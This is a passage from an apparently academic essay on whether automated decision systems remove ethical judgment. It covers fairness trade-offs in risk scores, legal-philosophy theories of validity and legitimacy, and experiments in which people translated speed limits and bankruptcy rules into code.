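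In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson applies this debate to machine learning. She considers the defense that a program which only produces a risk score leaves value judgments to its users. She allows, for the sake of argument, that this might keep the assignment of probabilities free of values, but points out that most such programs go on to classify people or trigger decisions. Jeffrey's answer doesn't help a program that recovers money, because the program must turn a probability into an action. It could help an agency whose software only shows an officer a probability, such as 70%. But the officer would then need her own threshold for acting, which returns judgment to the stage from which Schauer wanted to remove it.

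Some philosophers of technology argue that certain algorithms are value-laden in themselves, because designers with different values would have a rational reason to build them differently. One example is software that estimates the volume of blood in a heart from a scan. It must separate the lighter pixels, which show blood, from the darker ones, which show muscle, and a noisy image has no sharp border between them. Moving the cutoff changes the estimated volume and, in a borderline case, perhaps the diagnosis. A designer who worries more about missing heart disease than about needless treatment therefore has a reason to move it. Designers of a program that puts names in alphabetical order have no such reason to change it, because only one output is correct.

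An engineer may pick a cutoff because it looks about right, without thinking of patients. The algorithm still passes the test, because the test depends on what reasons designers could have, not on what they considered.

### Two incompatible kinds of fairness

A designer who wants to treat two groups fairly must also choose how to measure fairness. That choice was the subject of a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica correctly reported that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The program's makers replied, also correctly, that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending "regardless of race", as *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) quotes them.

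Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an equation that links four quantities. In terms of the invented agency, they are:

- p, the base rate: the share of a group that is hiding income;
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision: the share of flagged people who are hiding income;
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of honest people whom the program flags;
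- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of people hiding income whom it misses.

In a group of N people, the program correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of honest people it flags. Dividing that by the total number of honest people, N × (1 − p), gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ, unless the program never wrongly flags anyone. Suppose the agency's program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 2,000 people:

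| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People hiding income | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an honest person in group A is four times as likely to receive one. The agency could equalize the error rates by flagging 280 honest people in group B instead of 70, but then half of that group's flags would be wrong. Or it could keep the precision at 80% and lower group A's false positive rate to 4.4%, but then it would miss 82.5% of the people in group A who are hiding income, up from 30%. Unless prediction is perfect, no setting gives both groups the same precision and the same error rates.

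Chouldechova analyzed data from 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Her equation shows that a designer can't have both kinds of equality when base rates differ, but it doesn't settle which kind matters more. She stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The base rates also depend on a choice about what to count. ProPublica checked the scores against later arrests, and Johnson notes that rearrest is an imperfect stand-in for crime because it reflects biases against black people.

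The threshold raises the same sort of question. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as wrongly rating someone high-risk. Under the earlier formula, a ratio of 2.6 means rating people high-risk once their chance of reoffending passes 28%. A ratio of 15 lowers the threshold to about 6%, so the high-risk group would include people with a 90% chance of not reoffending.

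Johnson points out that the equation applies to any way of making decisions, so a judge who has never heard of false positive rates faces the same limits as software. These limits are therefore no reason to prefer human judges to software, which only makes the trade-off easier to measure.

### Defaults that nobody weighed

A program needs a threshold, but its designers can accept the customary value without thinking about it. This is a good objection to the claim that judgment is conserved.

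Many researchers seem to do this. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that medical prediction models often use a threshold of 0.5 by default. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) examines studies that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Almost all of these studies report results at 0.5 or at the threshold that maximizes the F1 score, a standard measure. But losing a customer costs the company two years of charges, while a retention offer costs $50. On those figures, the cheapest threshold was between 0.04 and 0.07.

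The usual measure of success has a similar default. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy, the share of cases that a program classifies correctly, was the most common measure at two of them, including one devoted to fairness and accountability. Choosing a program by its accuracy means treating both kinds of error as equally bad, so in criminal sentencing a wrongful imprisonment would count the same as a wrongful release. It seems unlikely that so many researchers each compared the two errors and found them equal. However, these are research papers, and designers of deployed systems may take more care.

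In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward distinguishes four senses in which a choice can involve values: values may justify it, motivate it or causally influence it, or the choice may affect something valuable. She applies these distinctions to the objection that scientists could always avoid value judgments by flipping a coin. Flipping a coin doesn't change whether the choice affects people, but it does mean that values needn't motivate the scientist to pick one option over the other. It also removes the need for values to justify the choice, though only because the scientist has given up on justifying it.

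Defenders of Rudner's conclusion answer that the decision to flip a coin is itself based on values, such as a wish to save time. That answer is less convincing for defaults, because a designer can leave a setting at 0.5 without deciding to, or even knowing that the setting exists.

Rudner's argument and Coan and Surden's conservation law both allow for value choices that nobody makes consciously. Rudner said that he was analyzing what accepting a hypothesis involves, not reporting what every scientist does. He wondered whether the scientists of the Manhattan Project had ever consciously asked how sure they should be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Coan and Surden write that the value choices in a model's answer may be "implicit and inadvertent". An inadvertent choice isn't an exercise of ethical judgment, so the conservation law is about choices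 with ethical consequences, whether or not anyone used ethical judgment in making them.

Removing all judgment is therefore possible in principle. An agency could install fraud software with its factory settings, let it send out accusations and never review them. The universal credit software came close to this in its handling of shifting paydays, an issue nobody seems to have raised during its design. But this does little to show that designers can remove judgment without loss. Rudner thought that scientists who ignore their value decisions, or make them haphazardly, leave an essential part of their method out of control. If an agency never looks at its software's threshold, the software will still treat claimants as if the agency had decided that a false accusation is no worse than a missed case.

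## Formal validity and legitimacy

If an agency leaves its fraud software on the default settings, the resulting accusations can still be formally valid. Their legitimacy depends on whether the agency has the right to make them and to take people's money as a result, and few legal philosophers think formal validity settles that question.

### Where validity comes from

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) wanted to explain legal validity without relying on morality or politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* illustrates his account with a new Californian statute. Some people gather in a hall, raise their hands and publish a document. These events create law only because California's constitution authorizes the legislature to make law this way, and the US Constitution in turn authorizes the state constitution.

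The recovery of 400 from the claimant with the late wages rests on a similar chain of authorization. The benefit regulation authorizes the recovery, an act of the legislature authorizes the regulation, and the constitution authorizes the act. But no higher legal norm authorizes the first constitution. A clause declaring it the supreme law does not authorize it, because any document can contain such a clause. Kelsen concluded that people who treat the law as binding have to presuppose that the constitution is valid, and he called what they presuppose the "basic norm". He was following David Hume, who argued that premises about what is the case never yield a conclusion about what ought to be. By that argument, the fact that people raised their hands cannot by itself make a law binding.

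A derivation in a formal grammar has the same limit. Every step from the start symbol S to the finished string applies a production, but the productions don't generate S or the list of productions, so somebody has to supply both. The analogy is imperfect because a constitution leaves the legislature free to pass any of countless laws, and people have to choose among them.

Kelsen thought that nobody is rationally compelled to presuppose the basic norm. An anarchist law professor can regard the law as "mere power relations" and still work out correctly what it requires. Similarly, someone can derive an output from a grammar without accepting that anyone ought to comply.

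Kelsen also held that a legal order is valid only if people mostly follow it, and that lawyers presuppose a new basic norm after a successful revolution. He treated being followed as a condition of validity and not its source, so his view does not support Startari's idea that rules have authority because they run. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that he could keep condition and source apart, since on his account a community's practice determines what its basic norm is.

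The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart ended the chain with a social fact. He argued that every developed legal system has a "rule of recognition", which identifies the features that are "a conclusive affirmative indication" that something is a rule of the group, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* quotes him. For example, officials might treat as law whatever the legislature passes and publishes. The rule of recognition exists because officials use it. Hart thought it made no sense to call it valid or invalid, just as nobody could check whether the standard metre bar in Paris was a metre long. *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* acknowledges that most philosophers consider his general theory of social rules a failure. One reason is that a legislature's authority is normative and so can't be just a practice, which is only something people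 do.

An automated system's output can be valid under its program's rules but not under the law. Australia's Robodebt system, for instance, demanded repayments that its software had calculated as designed but that the law didn't authorize.

### Valid laws and wicked ones

In *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946), the German jurist Gustav Radbruch discussed the case of Puttfarken, a clerk who had informed on a merchant for writing on a toilet wall that Hitler was a mass murderer. A court sentenced the merchant to death. After the war, another court convicted Puttfarken as an accomplice to murder, which implied that the judges had been murderers. Radbruch blamed the slogan "a law is a law" for leaving German lawyers defenseless against statutes that were themselves criminal. He thought power could force people to obey a statute but could never give them a duty to obey it.

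Radbruch's formula has two parts. An unjust statute remains valid unless its conflict with justice reaches an "intolerable degree". But if lawmakers deliberately betray equality, which he considered the core of justice, the result isn't law at all. He set the first threshold high because people need to know what the law is, and he thought justice itself requires that certainty. The rule that caught the late wages would fall far below that threshold. A regulation written to strip one ethnic group of its benefits would not be law under the second part, however faithfully a program applied it.

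Hart (1958), in *Separation of Law and Morals*, replied that Radbruch still gave validity too much importance. Calling a rule valid doesn't settle whether anyone should obey it, so we don't need to deny that wicked laws are laws. "Law is not morality; do not let it supplant morality," he wrote. Hart was defending legal positivism, the view that a law's validity doesn't depend on its moral merit. Positivists can still care about merit. Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, two of Hart's predecessors, thought people had a plain moral obligation to resist sufficiently wicked laws.

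Hart's main example was a woman who wanted to be rid of her husband and in 1944 reported him for insulting Hitler. A court sentenced him to death, though the authorities sent him to the front instead. In 1949 a West German court convicted her of illegally depriving him of his liberty. Hart believed the court had reached this verdict by declaring the Nazi statute void. He would have preferred an openly retrospective law, which at least would have made it clear that punishing her meant sacrificing an important principle.

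Hart had the facts wrong. Dyzenhaus's *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited* explains that the court had accepted the statute as law and convicted the woman because she had no duty to inform and had used the court-martial as her instrument. Hart later added a correcting footnote, saying readers could treat his version as hypothetical. In a similar 1952 case, Germany's Federal Supreme Court found that the court-martial had misapplied the law of its own time. The statute covered only public remarks, and a death sentence for something said between spouses was plainly disproportionate. A ruling that seemed valid but immoral may therefore have been invalid too, and it took careful legal interpretation to discover this.

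Hart also pointed out that the opposite of a mechanical decision is an intelligent one, which need not be moral. A Nazi judge could choose a sentence thoughtfully by asking what would best terrorize the public. Restoring an officer's judgment to a benefit system therefore doesn't guarantee that she will use it well.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered Hart in *Positivism and fidelity to law* (1958), arguing that nobody can create law without respecting an internal "morality of order". He later set out eight requirements. Laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must follow them. Automated systems can fail several of these. The invented agency would violate the last requirement if it published a rule that let officers waive debts but its software deleted every waiver. If it kept its fraud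 threshold secret, it would violate the requirement that laws be public.

Waldron (2008), in *Positivism and Legality*, argues that Hart never gave Fuller a clear answer, because he was inconsistent about whether Fuller's eight principles are necessary for law and whether they have moral significance. Hart once remarked scornfully that poisoning has principles of good technique too. The remark has some force, since a government could follow all eight principles and still set cruel benefit rules. But a claimant who knows the rules in advance can at least plan around them, which she can't do if they are secret.

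### What could make a decision legitimate

Weber gave the best-known descriptive account of legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he thought that a regime is legitimate if the people living under it believe in its authority, whether because of tradition, a leader's charisma or trust in its legality. Trust in legality gives correct procedure a large role. If claimants accept the agency's decisions because the benefit rules produced them, those decisions are legitimate in Weber's sense. But the decisions lose that legitimacy if claimants stop believing in the rules' authority. Most users of the Ethereum network, for example, backed reversing a withdrawal that the code of an investment fund called The DAO had allowed.

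The German jurist Carl Schmitt attacked the reliance on legality in *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932). If law is whatever a majority passes by the right procedure, a party that wins power once can legally change the rules so that its rivals never win again. Schmitt thought such a system depends on all parties having an equal chance of power, which the procedure alone can't protect. His remedy was a stronger president backed by popular vote, and he joined the Nazi Party in 1933, but the objection doesn't depend on his politics.

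In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's approval. Radbruch quotes a postwar prosecutor who argued that Nazi legislation had never been valid, because Hitler had secured the necessary two-thirds majority by having the Communist members arrested and threatening others. This objection concerns how the act passed, so it doesn't answer Schmitt, whose worry would apply equally to an act passed without arrests or threats.

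The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann came closest to treating correct process as enough for legitimacy. In a 1969 book on legitimation through procedure, he defined legitimacy as a general readiness, within certain limits, to accept decisions before knowing what they will be. A trial can produce this readiness even in people who lose. Before the result is known, they present their evidence, answer questions and behave as though the court is the right place to settle the matter. If they complain afterward, other people tend to see a private grievance, so the losers find it hard to gather support. In Luhmann's view, a decision could be legitimate even if the losers disagreed with it or it was unjust.

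Luhmann's account explains well how institutions can make thousands of unpopular decisions without a revolt. It gives less support to automation, because his mechanism depends on people taking part before they know the result. The claimant with the late wages cannot take part if the software recovers the 400 before she hears about it. An appeal hearing might work as he describes, but the derivation alone would not.

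The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that following a procedure can make a decision legitimate only if there are good reasons for having that procedure. In his later work, he held that a norm is justified only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) uses his ideas to argue that because AI systems can't take part in such discussions, they have only a procedural legitimacy derived from the people and institutions that deploy them. Habermas's test is hard to apply because people who disagree about a benefit rule will probably also disagree about what everyone could accept. Habermas himself conceded that general theories of justification are "peculiarly abstract" compared with actual forms of rule.

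On Raz's test, a person can have authority over others without their agreement. She normally has it if following her directives is likely to make them better at doing what they have reason to do than relying on their own judgment would. A taxpayer who has reason to pay her fair share, but would probably miscalculate it, does better to accept the figure from reliable tax software. Raz's account is therefore fairly favorable to automation. But a derivation shows only that a directive came from the system, not that following the system helps people. If the invented agency's software often misreads late wages, claimants might do better to work out for themselves what they owe.

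Some philosophers think that a process can make decisions rightful. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, reports David Estlund's view that a state is legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands "owing to the process by which they were produced". Estlund means a democratic process. Enoch notes that even the connection between democracy and legitimacy isn't obvious, so philosophers have to argue for it.

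### Four combinations

The invented agency can illustrate how validity and legitimacy, in the normative sense, come apart.

| | Legitimate | Not legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | An elected legislature passes and publishes the benefit rule. The agency recovers 400 from a claimant who earned 1,500 in April, and she can appeal. | A legislature that bars one region's people from voting passes, in correct form, a law that halves benefits in that region alone. The software applies it without error. |
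| Not valid | A flood destroys the payroll records. The agency's elected board publicly decides to repeat last month's payments, although only the legislature may suspend the usual calculation. | A clerk invents a debt for a neighbor she dislikes and keeps the money. |

These examples are meant to be easy, but theories of legitimacy differ on some of them. Someone who thinks officials never have the right to exceed their legal powers will say the board acted illegitimately. The law that halves benefits could even be legitimate in Weber's sense if the people of the region believed in the legislature's authority.

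A legitimate authority can also make bad decisions. According to the encyclopedia's entry on legitimacy, the American philosopher John Rawls held that political institutions can be legitimate but unjust. The recovery of the late wages may therefore be valid, come from an agency entitled to administer the benefit, and still be wrong. Courts can also uphold harsh decisions as valid, as Dutch courts did for years with demands to repay childcare benefits.

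### What a derivation leaves unproved

Startari's claim that whatever the rules derive is legitimate can now be set out as an argument:

1. The system's rules derive this output.
2. Whatever the system's rules derive is legitimate.
3. So this output is legitimate.

A derivation proves the first premise. The second premise is a theory of legitimacy, and a rather bold one, since even Luhmann required more than rule-following. It needs a defense like those Raz, Habermas and Estlund give for their own theories.

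The system can't provide this defense by deriving the second premise as one of its outputs. Anyone can write a grammar that generates the sentence "Whatever these rules derive is legitimate", just as anyone can write a constitution that declares itself supreme. Suppose two grammars generate that sentence, but one derives "recover" for the late wages and the other derives "waive". Both derivations are formally valid, but the agency can't both take the 400 and leave it with the claimant. It needs a reason to choose one grammar over the other, and neither derivation provides one.

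Startari could reply that by "legitimate" he means "derivable". The second premise would then be true by definition, but it would no longer give the claimant a reason to pay or the agency a right to make her pay.

A defender of automation could better support the second premise by arguing that an elected legislature chose the rules after open debate, that everybody can read them, and that claimants can appeal. These are good reasons to accept many of the agency's decisions. But they depend on the legislature, publication and appeals, so they would no longer apply if a private firm secretly installed the same program.

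### Authority over people who can't disobey

Recent philosophers have asked what would give the people behind automated systems a right to use them. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar (2022) separates three questions about power: what it is for, how people exercise it and who has the right to do so. He uses "legitimacy" only for the second question and calls the third "authority". He argues that using power wisely isn't enough, because the people subject to it should also be able to limit it and decide who holds it.

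A correct derivation answers only part of the "how" question. It shows that the agency followed its own rules in the claimant's case, but not that she could have known the rules or can challenge the result.

Lazar also argues that authority has to be public. He imagines a town that deputizes 100 litter constables at random, using a computer system that works in secret and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passerby to pick up some litter. She was chosen but can't show it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. A benefit decision has a similar defect if nobody outside the agency could ever check how it was derived. Lazar thinks the agency must be able to give explanations that let a reasonably competent citizen determine whether it is using its power properly, though it doesn't have to explain every decision to every claimant.

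In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar imagines a virtual city called Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes forbidden actions impossible. Nobody can steal, so the city needs no law against theft, no punishment and no obedience. Its designers still decide what everyone can do and say, and Lazar asks what gives them that right. The question seems more pressing because no one can resist the rules, though it would be easy to answer if rules had authority simply because the software enforces them.

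The example also shows two benefits of ordinary law that people may overlook. A law usually has to be public to work, because people can't follow rules they don't know, and people can break a law in protest. Software can enforce a rule without people knowing about it or cooperating. The invented agency can deduct the 400 from the claimant's next payment, for example, so somebody has to build in notice and a way to object.

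Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, fairness or accuracy. They distrust acceptance partly because people become less willing to question a system once they use it every day. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, studies acceptance because a system that works well can still provoke resistance if people don't recognize its right to govern them. He recommends that recognized public institutions set the rules and explain them in familiar terms, and that people be able to have decisions reviewed. Stone and Mittelstadt could welcome these measures, but they would want to know whether the power was justified as well as whether people thought it was.

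Stone and Mittelstadt also accept that a decision-maker that already holds a power legitimately may not need a new justification to automate its use. They worry more about changes in who holds power. For example, a software supplier that picks the agency's fraud threshold gains influence over claimants that no legislature gave it.

Even if the legislature wrote every rule, its authority might not extend to every result. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that some decisions, including those that involve coercive power or moral judgments nobody can fully specify in advance, remain legitimate only under human authority. When a program applies a rule to circumstances its writers didn't anticipate, they haven't made that decision just by writing the rule. This view seems too strict for ordinary benefit awards, since legislatures often choose broad rules knowing they will produce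 some surprises. It is more persuasive when a surprise costs someone a month's income. If nobody in the legislature thought about late wages, the agency can't say the legislature decided that this claimant should lose 400, but an officer or tribunal with the power to review her case could still make that decision.

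## Experiments in which people turn laws into code

Software has to handle cases that lawmakers didn't think about, and a programmer may have decided how. Researchers have studied these decisions by giving several programmers the same rule and comparing the results.

### How many speeding tickets?

A speed limit seems easy to automate because the program compares two numbers and speeding is usually a strict liability offense, meaning that drivers can be guilty without having intended to speed. For the 2013 paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes them as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. Each student received speed readings from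 a commuter's Toyota Prius and a file of speed limits. Working alone, they had two weeks to write a program that would count the violations and issue mock tickets.

The researchers told one group to follow the letter of the law and another to follow its intent. They gave a third group a detailed written specification, checked by a computer scientist and an attorney, and a spoken briefing on it. The drive lasted about an hour, and according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, some programs issued no tickets for it, while others issued one for every reading above the limit.

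The task was difficult partly because the car recorded its speed continuously, while a police officer with a speed gun usually takes a single reading. The students had to decide whether consecutive readings above the limit counted as one offense or several. They also had to decide whether speeding for longer was more serious, and whether to tolerate small excesses.

A hypothetical drive shows how much these decisions matter. A car records its speed once a second on a road with a 50 mph limit. It travels at 52 mph for 40 seconds, at 50 for the next 3 and at 57 for the next 20.

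| What the program counts as an offense | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 | 60 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 50 | 2 |
| Each run above 50, ignoring breaks of under 10 seconds | 1 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 55 | 1 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 60 | 0 |

All five programs do the arithmetic correctly, but they differ because a limit of 50 doesn't settle what counts as one offense. This is a small instance of Kant's regress. The choice has ethical consequences, since 60 fines for about a minute of mild speeding could ruin a driver. But a student might count every reading just because that program is the easiest to write.

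Some students, particularly in the group following the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer probably would. Afterward, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads that their own programs policed. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one said no, and that she would agree if she could build in an exception for herself.

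The experiment also showed a reason for leniency, because on hilly roads the car went over the speed limit even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit. A designer can allow for this by adding a margin, as some real systems do. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*). *Inside Baseball* (2026) finds a deliberate gap between a clear rule and how an automated system for calling balls and strikes enforces it.

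A margin of this kind treats everyone alike, but it can't distinguish a driver rushing to a hospital from one showing off. Hartzog and colleagues point out that an algorithm forces its designers to make all such contextual decisions in advance. They recommend that a government automating one stage of law enforcement preserve human involvement at another. Coan and Surden's conservation law predicts that judgment will reappear somewhere by itself, but Hartzog and colleagues think officials need to make sure it does.

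### Fifteen versions of a bankruptcy rule

Most of the students' programs are hard to call wrong, because the speed limit didn't determine a correct number of tickets. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) used a law that is partly settled and partly open. US bankruptcy can release people from many debts, but the excerpt used in the study lists exceptions, including student loans, child support, alimony and debts from fraud.

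It is settled that courts consider each debt separately. A father who owes child support has to keep paying it, but he may still be able to have his medical bills cancelled. The treatment of student loans is still open. A court can cancel them if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Most US courts use the *Brunner* test, under which the debtor must prove that she couldn't maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that she has made good-faith efforts to repay. Courts in two federal circuits are more lenient and consider all the circumstances.

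Fifteen teams each turned the excerpt into a web tool that asked users about their debts and told them whether the exceptions applied. Five teams were computer scientists working alone, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. They had up to five hours, including a warm-up exercise, and all finished in time. The researchers then tested the tools on hypothetical people with different combinations of debts.

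Only two of the 15 tools handled the combinations correctly, one from the nine teams without a law student and one from the six teams that had one. Some tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had student loans never learned that she might be able to escape them. Others made debts from fraud disappear if the debtor enrolled in school. One member of a pair said this "doesn't seem right", but added that it seemed to be the law.

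Escher and colleagues present these results as a challenge to Surden's thesis that determinate law is suitable for software. The results show that a team can easily get determinate law wrong. But Surden was asking where officials' decisions are predictable. They are predictable on this point, so the researchers could tell that 13 tools were wrong. These were ordinary mistakes about what the law requires, and a more careful team could have corrected them without making any ethical judgment.

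The teams' treatment of undue hardship is more relevant to ethical judgment. None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognized the phrase as legally ambiguous. Six repeated it and left users to work out whether it applied to them. Two copied a definition from disability law, where it means hardship for an employer. One left hardship out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel.

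All six law students saw the ambiguity, but five of their teams resolved it with a stricter test than courts apply. Many of the law students replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have canceled the loans of people who weren't living in poverty. One tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges don't require that much deprivation, and they let debtors keep some small pleasure such as a television or a pet. The sixth team told users to consult a lawyer.

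The law students wanted categories that a program could apply. One said of the vaguer wording that "we won't be able to code it". This concern explains why they chose a precise test but not why they chose a harsh one, since a cutoff at twice the poverty line is just as easy to program. Escher and colleagues leave open whether coding generally makes vague laws harsher. Some errors in their study helped debtors, such as the vanishing fraud debts.

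The participants didn't notice their mistakes. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 were willing to put their tool on a public legal advice website. Fifteen would have let court clerks with no legal training record its output as the official outcome of a case. Four of the six law students agreed to the website, but none agreed to the use in court. One of them explained that the tool handled only unambiguous cases and didn't allow for exceptions even in those.

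The study is too small to show whether adding a legal expert helps, with one success in six against one in nine. The participants were students who worked together for a few hours and were not required to test their software systematically. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those at nonprofits and legal hackathons, and they warn against applying the results to firms like the maker of TurboTax, which has refined its software over decades.

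### Whether a better specification would help

After the speed-limit experiment, Shay and her colleagues recommended detailed specifications and rigorous testing. For the invented drive, a specification might require one ticket for each unbroken run of readings above 55. Every program that followed it correctly would then issue one ticket.

The experiment's range, from no tickets to one per reading, combines all three groups of students, so we can't tell from it how much the written specification reduced the differences between programs, or whether any remained. Even if a specification made every program agree, whoever wrote it would still have chosen 55. According to Robohub, the researchers thought someone with real authority to make rules should make such decisions, and cautioned governments against leaving them to outside contractors.

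The bankruptcy experiment shows how specifications can fail. In five of the six mixed teams, the partners worked from a written outline, a flowchart or something similar, because spoken instructions had led to misunderstandings. Several of these documents didn't cover users with more than one kind of debt, so the programmer had to guess. One law student pointed out that the tool skipped a question. His partner gestured at the outline and replied that "the problem's with the questions", and they made no further changes.

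In the mixed team that succeeded, by contrast, the law student read passages from court decisions aloud, asked how the code worked and eventually wrote his instructions as pseudocode, a halfway stage between English and a programming language. Two computer scientists, including his partner, discussed the law at length with a law student, and both refused to let their tools decide court cases.

A lawyer could also check the finished code against the law. *Catala* (2021) describes a programming language designed to let lawyers do this and reports a small study of French lawyers who had taken a two-hour course. The researchers planted a bug in some coded US tax law. Seven of the lawyers said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of the seven found the bug. *Catala* calls this very encouraging after so little training, and the lawyers might have done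 better with French law. An agency that relied on their approval would still have missed the error most of the time.

Sometimes the fault is in the law itself. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) gives examples of numerical rules in European traffic regulations that have strange mathematical consequences. It concludes that some of these consequences could have gone unnoticed even if lawmakers had written the rules in code from the start.

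Some governments are trying to publish laws as code, an approach known as "rules as code". According to Australian commentators cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), only prescriptive rules translate readily, and provisions requiring judgment need a human decision-maker. That is a sensible starting point, but even a prescriptive rule can need fresh judgment when the technology for enforcing it changes, though its wording stays the same. For example, a speed limit is about as prescriptive as a rule can be, yet it is much less clear for a car that takes thousands of readings than for an officer who takes one.

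None of these experiments tested code written by language models. A model asked to automate the speed limit would have to fill the same gaps in the law as the students did, because its program must determine how many tickets to issue. Several copies of one model might fill those gaps more uniformly than the 52 students did, but their agreement wouldn't show that the number of tickets was fair.

### Labeling facts instead of judging violations

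Developers can avoid writing detailed rules by training a model on examples that people have labeled. They may hope to keep ethical judgment out of the labels by asking people only about facts and letting a computer apply the rule. For example, if a building bans large dogs, people could label which dogs are large, and the computer could mark those dogs as violations.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same results as asking people directly about violations. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and a policy for comments on an online forum. Each prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and divided them into two groups:

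- The descriptive group didn't see the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present in a picture or comment, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant said yes to any of them.
- The normative group saw the rule and said whether the picture or comment violated it. They then selected the features that justified their answer.

For each rule, 20 people in each group labeled 2,000 items. The descriptive group's labels produced more violations under all four rules, although in principle the two methods should give the same answers. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The groups' answers differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, including 63% of the meals whose features people often disagreed about.

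Differences of this size can change an outcome. Suppose 11 of 20 people in the descriptive group call a dog large, but only 8 of 20 in the normative group say it breaks the rule. If the majority decides, the dog has to leave under the first method but can stay under the second.

The normative group may have answered differently because it knew more about the setting, since a dog can seem larger or smaller depending on where it will live. To test this, the researchers told a third group what the features were for, but not the rule. For example, they asked this group to identify features relevant to whether a dog would fit in a small indoor space. The gap between factual and normative answers remained. Whether participants gave their verdict before or after considering the features made no significant difference, nor did asking about compliance instead of violation.

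Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them against the normative group's verdicts on new items. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. On the comments, switching a small model from factual to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.54%, while switching to a larger model trained on factual labels improved it by only 2.12%.

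The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone. In the earlier threshold formula, such people set a higher threshold because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed violation. This would explain why the normative group found fewer violations, but the experiment didn't measure how sure people were or how they weighed the two kinds of error.

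Calling the models trained on facts inaccurate also assumes that the normative group was right. Schauer might reply that this group failed to enforce the rule, and that the factual labels matched the rule as written. The experiment can't settle this, because nobody has an independent measure of when a dog counts as large. It does show that developers who remove normative judgment from the labels can make a system stricter without intending to.

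How far this applies to real decisions is uncertain because the rules were fictional, the participants weren't trained officials, and their decisions had no real consequences. An officer who knows that a family will lose its benefits might be more lenient than these participants, and one who has seen a lot of fraud might be stricter.

Training a model on normative labels doesn't by itself put judgment into each decision either. The 20 people who looked at a dog may have considered what would be fair to its owner, but the model trained on their answers classifies the next dog without anyone considering its owner.

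## Experiments in which language models decide cases

A model trained on people's verdicts about dogs or dress codes only sorts items into categories. Researchers have also given language models whole case files and asked them to rule, often in cases where the law and fairness favor different outcomes. The results show whether considerations of fairness change a model's rulings, but they can't show whether a model that rules fairly has exercised ethical judgment, since Moor's date program did good for years without exercising ethical judgment.

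### A war-crimes appeal

One of these experiments was first run on human judges. In 2016 the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help toward those crimes.

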